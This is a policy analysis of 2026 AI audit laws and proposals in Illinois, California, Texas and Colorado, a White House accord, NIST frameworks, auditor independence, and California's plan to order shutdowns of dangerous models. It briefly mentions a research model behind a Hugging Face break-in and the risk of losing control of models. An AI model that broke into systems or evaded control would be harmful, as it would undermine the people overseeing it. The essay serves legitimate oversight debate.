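The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. The developer must provide whatever materials the auditor reasonably needs, and the lead auditor signs the report. Assessing internal controls goes a little beyond checking compliance, since the auditor must judge how well the company manages itself, but the auditor doesn't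 have to judge whether the company's capability thresholds are too high.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. In accounting, such standards govern how an auditor gathers evidence and reports on it, while separate accounting standards govern what a company must put in its books. Illinois has no equivalent of those accounting standards for AI developers, so the auditor will have to use the developer's own framework for most of the technical detail.

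Much will depend on what counts as "material". Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. One auditor might omit this as trivial, while another might report it because the deadline existed to catch dangerous abilities early. The auditor also has to know which promises were in force at the time. Anthropic had five successive versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an annual auditor would have had to check its conduct in each period against the version then in force.

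The developer hires the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This rule presumably permits an ordinary fee, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. It might exclude a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, but a court or the Attorney General would have to decide whether a commercial partnership is a "financial interest".

A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving it, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the full report. The Attorney General can then use its signed list of the company's departures to seek civil penalties, without having to subpoena the facts. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach. Neither Mondaq nor the California committee mentions any legal protection for a developer that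 passes the audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. This is a change from 2025, when an audit duty in New York's RAISE Act met fierce opposition and legislators removed it, according to CSIS. The companies may have come to think that audits are useful. They may also have noticed that this audit measures them largely against their own documents, and that three similar state laws are easier to comply with than fifty different ones. OpenAI said that California, New York and Illinois were creating a "de facto national framework".

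### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal with auditors rather than developers. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for that status and lose it (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

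An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods for testing whether a model is safe, so the agency doesn't have to write a test itself. The agency judges the applicant, taking into account existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Hiring an approved organisation is voluntary, and a developer that does so may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

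An audit can still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit under a standard "identified" through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A private standard could therefore gain some legal effect once the agency identifies it, although the agency cannot make anyone follow it. The clause refers to the fact of an audit and does not mention passing, so a plaintiff might use an audit report as evidence against a developer that commissioned the audit and ignored its warning.

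Earlier drafts offered developers far more protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the March 2025 version as providing "civil immunity" for harm from models that a designated private body had certified. Another draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. European companies get similar protection from harmonised standards, but under this draft a private certifier would have chosen the requirements. Under the final wording, a judge or jury has to weigh the audit alongside the other evidence. This is safer while nobody knows how good the auditors will be, but it gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit.

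AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors' main duties are to stay independent of the company they examine, sign their reports and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

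Legislators weakened one of these rules before enactment. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after finishing the work. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Evaluators and developers recruit from each other, so an auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit has a reason to be lenient.

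### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

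"Auditor" has a looser meaning in the Accord than in Illinois. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators may satisfy the Accord, but none of the four is responsible for reporting whether the company as a whole follows its framework. The Accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely told the public it had an external auditor might face the kind of claim California has brought against OpenAI, that its assurances misled people.

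The table sets the four measures side by side.

| | Who writes the criteria | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What a report changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators set general duties, and each developer supplies the detail in its framework | The developer, which must hire one | The Attorney General can obtain the report and use it to seek penalties |
| California SB 813 | Auditors propose methods, and the state decides which auditors qualify | The developer, if it wants an audit | The audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it |
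| California AB 1405 | Legislators, but only for the conduct of auditors | Normally the company that wants the audit | Nothing for the developer, but an auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration |
| White House Accord | In practice, the companies and the evaluators they engage | The company | Nothing directly |

### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show what an auditor's conclusion is based on. Two auditors can sign the same conclusion even though one may have read documents the company selected, while the other searched its systems and questioned its staff.

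Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a review of risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

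Most outside assessments fall short of even the first level because they use only public information and products. Readers often cannot tell under what conditions a test took place or whether someone softened a negative finding. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. The August inquiry at OpenAI fits this description closely, although it took place seven months after the paper appeared. METR's later arrangement, under which Anthropic has no veto over publication, looks closer to AAL-2.

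Current assessments also tend to examine models one at a time. An audit of products on sale would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making too, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An Illinois-style annual report could be out of date long before the next one, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart.

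SB 315 seems to give auditors enough access for an AAL-2 audit, but it doesn't specify a level of assurance. A developer could publish a reassuring summary without telling readers how thorough the audit was. Requiring the summary to state the level would be an easy improvement.

Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's authors, and their organisations could gain work if legislators adopted its advice. But the paper also calls for measures that would constrain them, including cooling-off periods before auditors take jobs with developers and an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals at Enron and other companies. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

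### Borrowing criteria from NIST

A legislature can cite another organisation's document instead of writing its own technical criteria, as American states have done with the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions.

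Some state laws prohibit certain conduct but give a defence to companies that have followed a recognised framework. Ohio created a similar defence for data breaches in 2018, based on NIST's cybersecurity guidance and other standards. A company can ignore such guidance without breaking the law, but it has less protection if something goes wrong.

Texas adopted this approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act bans, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and otherwise "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. For example, a complying company would have a defence if its review found that a manager had set up a hiring tool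 to reject applicants of one religion.

It is unclear exactly what substantial compliance with NIST's 200 optional suggestions means. NIST wrote them for organisations to choose from, and its main framework expressly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. If the Texas Attorney General contests the defence, a judge will have to decide the minimum a company must do to comply, probably with help from expert witnesses. A company would have to show more than that it was "informed by" NIST's work, as OpenAI puts it in its Frontier Governance Framework.

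Texas law also refers to the "most recent version", so NIST can change the terms of the defence without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. A federal revision made for political reasons could therefore change what a company has to prove under Texas law.

A state can easily withdraw such legal effect, as Colorado did in 2026. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to manage the risk of discrimination, and NIST's framework was one of the benchmarks. A company that found and cured a violation could have used its compliance with the framework as a defence. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and in May they replaced it with a narrower law about notices, explanations and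 human review, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law dropped the risk-management duties and the NIST defence before any company could use the defence.

### The November recommendations

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom released a report whose central proposal is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This would take the writing of criteria away from developers. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the state's emergency office and four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

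Under the plan, the verification organisations from SB 813 would need a licence and their work would become compulsory. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, says these organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

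These recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office. The politics have shifted considerably since 2024, when Newsom himself vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. As late as June 2026, CSIS concluded that the idea had lost support.

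The best argument for the change is how developers have used their current freedom. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge because a careful company cannot slow down alone, and a common minimum would reduce that problem, at least among companies that do business in California. OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the document it wrote for SB 53. If the state set the duty, a company could no longer lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework. Auditors would also apply the same standard to every developer, so the public could compare audit reports.

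The plan also addresses who picks the auditor. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

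*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence that this can work. It describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. But Gujarat had a numerical limit for auditors to check and plenty of audit firms to choose from, and California does not yet have either.

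### Expertise, speed and federal law

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member commission set standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. Legislators dropped the commission. The objection applies more strongly to the November plan, because the state would write requirements that companies must meet. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and other trade groups had also called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

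The trade groups have an interest in delay, but they are right about the shortage. Officials should probably begin with the subjects that people already understand. They could require a developer to keep dangerous tests off the internet, have outsiders try to break the containment, and record who responded to each alarm. Engineers know how to check these things, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A limit on how much help a model may give with biological weapons is much harder to set, and the state has no method for setting one that the companies lack.

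The Chamber also argued that officially advisory standards can turn into "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the public notice, comment and judicial review that California requires for regulations. This concern applies to the November plan even if the state adopts its baseline standards properly. If the state requires containment to be "effective" and licensed auditors decide which tests prove it, the auditors, rather than the developer, will decide much of what the law demands. Auditors are more independent, but developers and the public should still have some way to contest the tests.

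A test written into a regulation may be obsolete within months, which is a reason for the state to set the required result and let auditors update the methods. Some also fear that the rules will come too late. SB 813's criteria are not due until 2028 and AB 1405's registry until 2029, although Newsom has ordered agencies to move faster. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Wiblin argues that limits on AI systems designing their successors must be in place within nine months. His forecast is disputed, but the standards process would look slow even on a longer timeline.

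Congress could also displace the whole scheme by overriding state laws on AI, though in 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. A president cannot override them by executive order alone. Trump's order of December 2025 instead created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some federal funding. Wiblin thinks a bill to override the states is unlikely to pass soon and that the courts are the bigger danger. California has a helpful precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court let it ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. An order to shut down a model used worldwide would be a harder case, because it would reach far beyond sales in California.

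Newsom wants Congress to adopt his framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. A weaker federal law that barred states from going further would end both Illinois's audits and California's plans. But a federal law could be stricter in some respects. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require twice-yearly audits of adequacy, which is more than Illinois will require in 2028.
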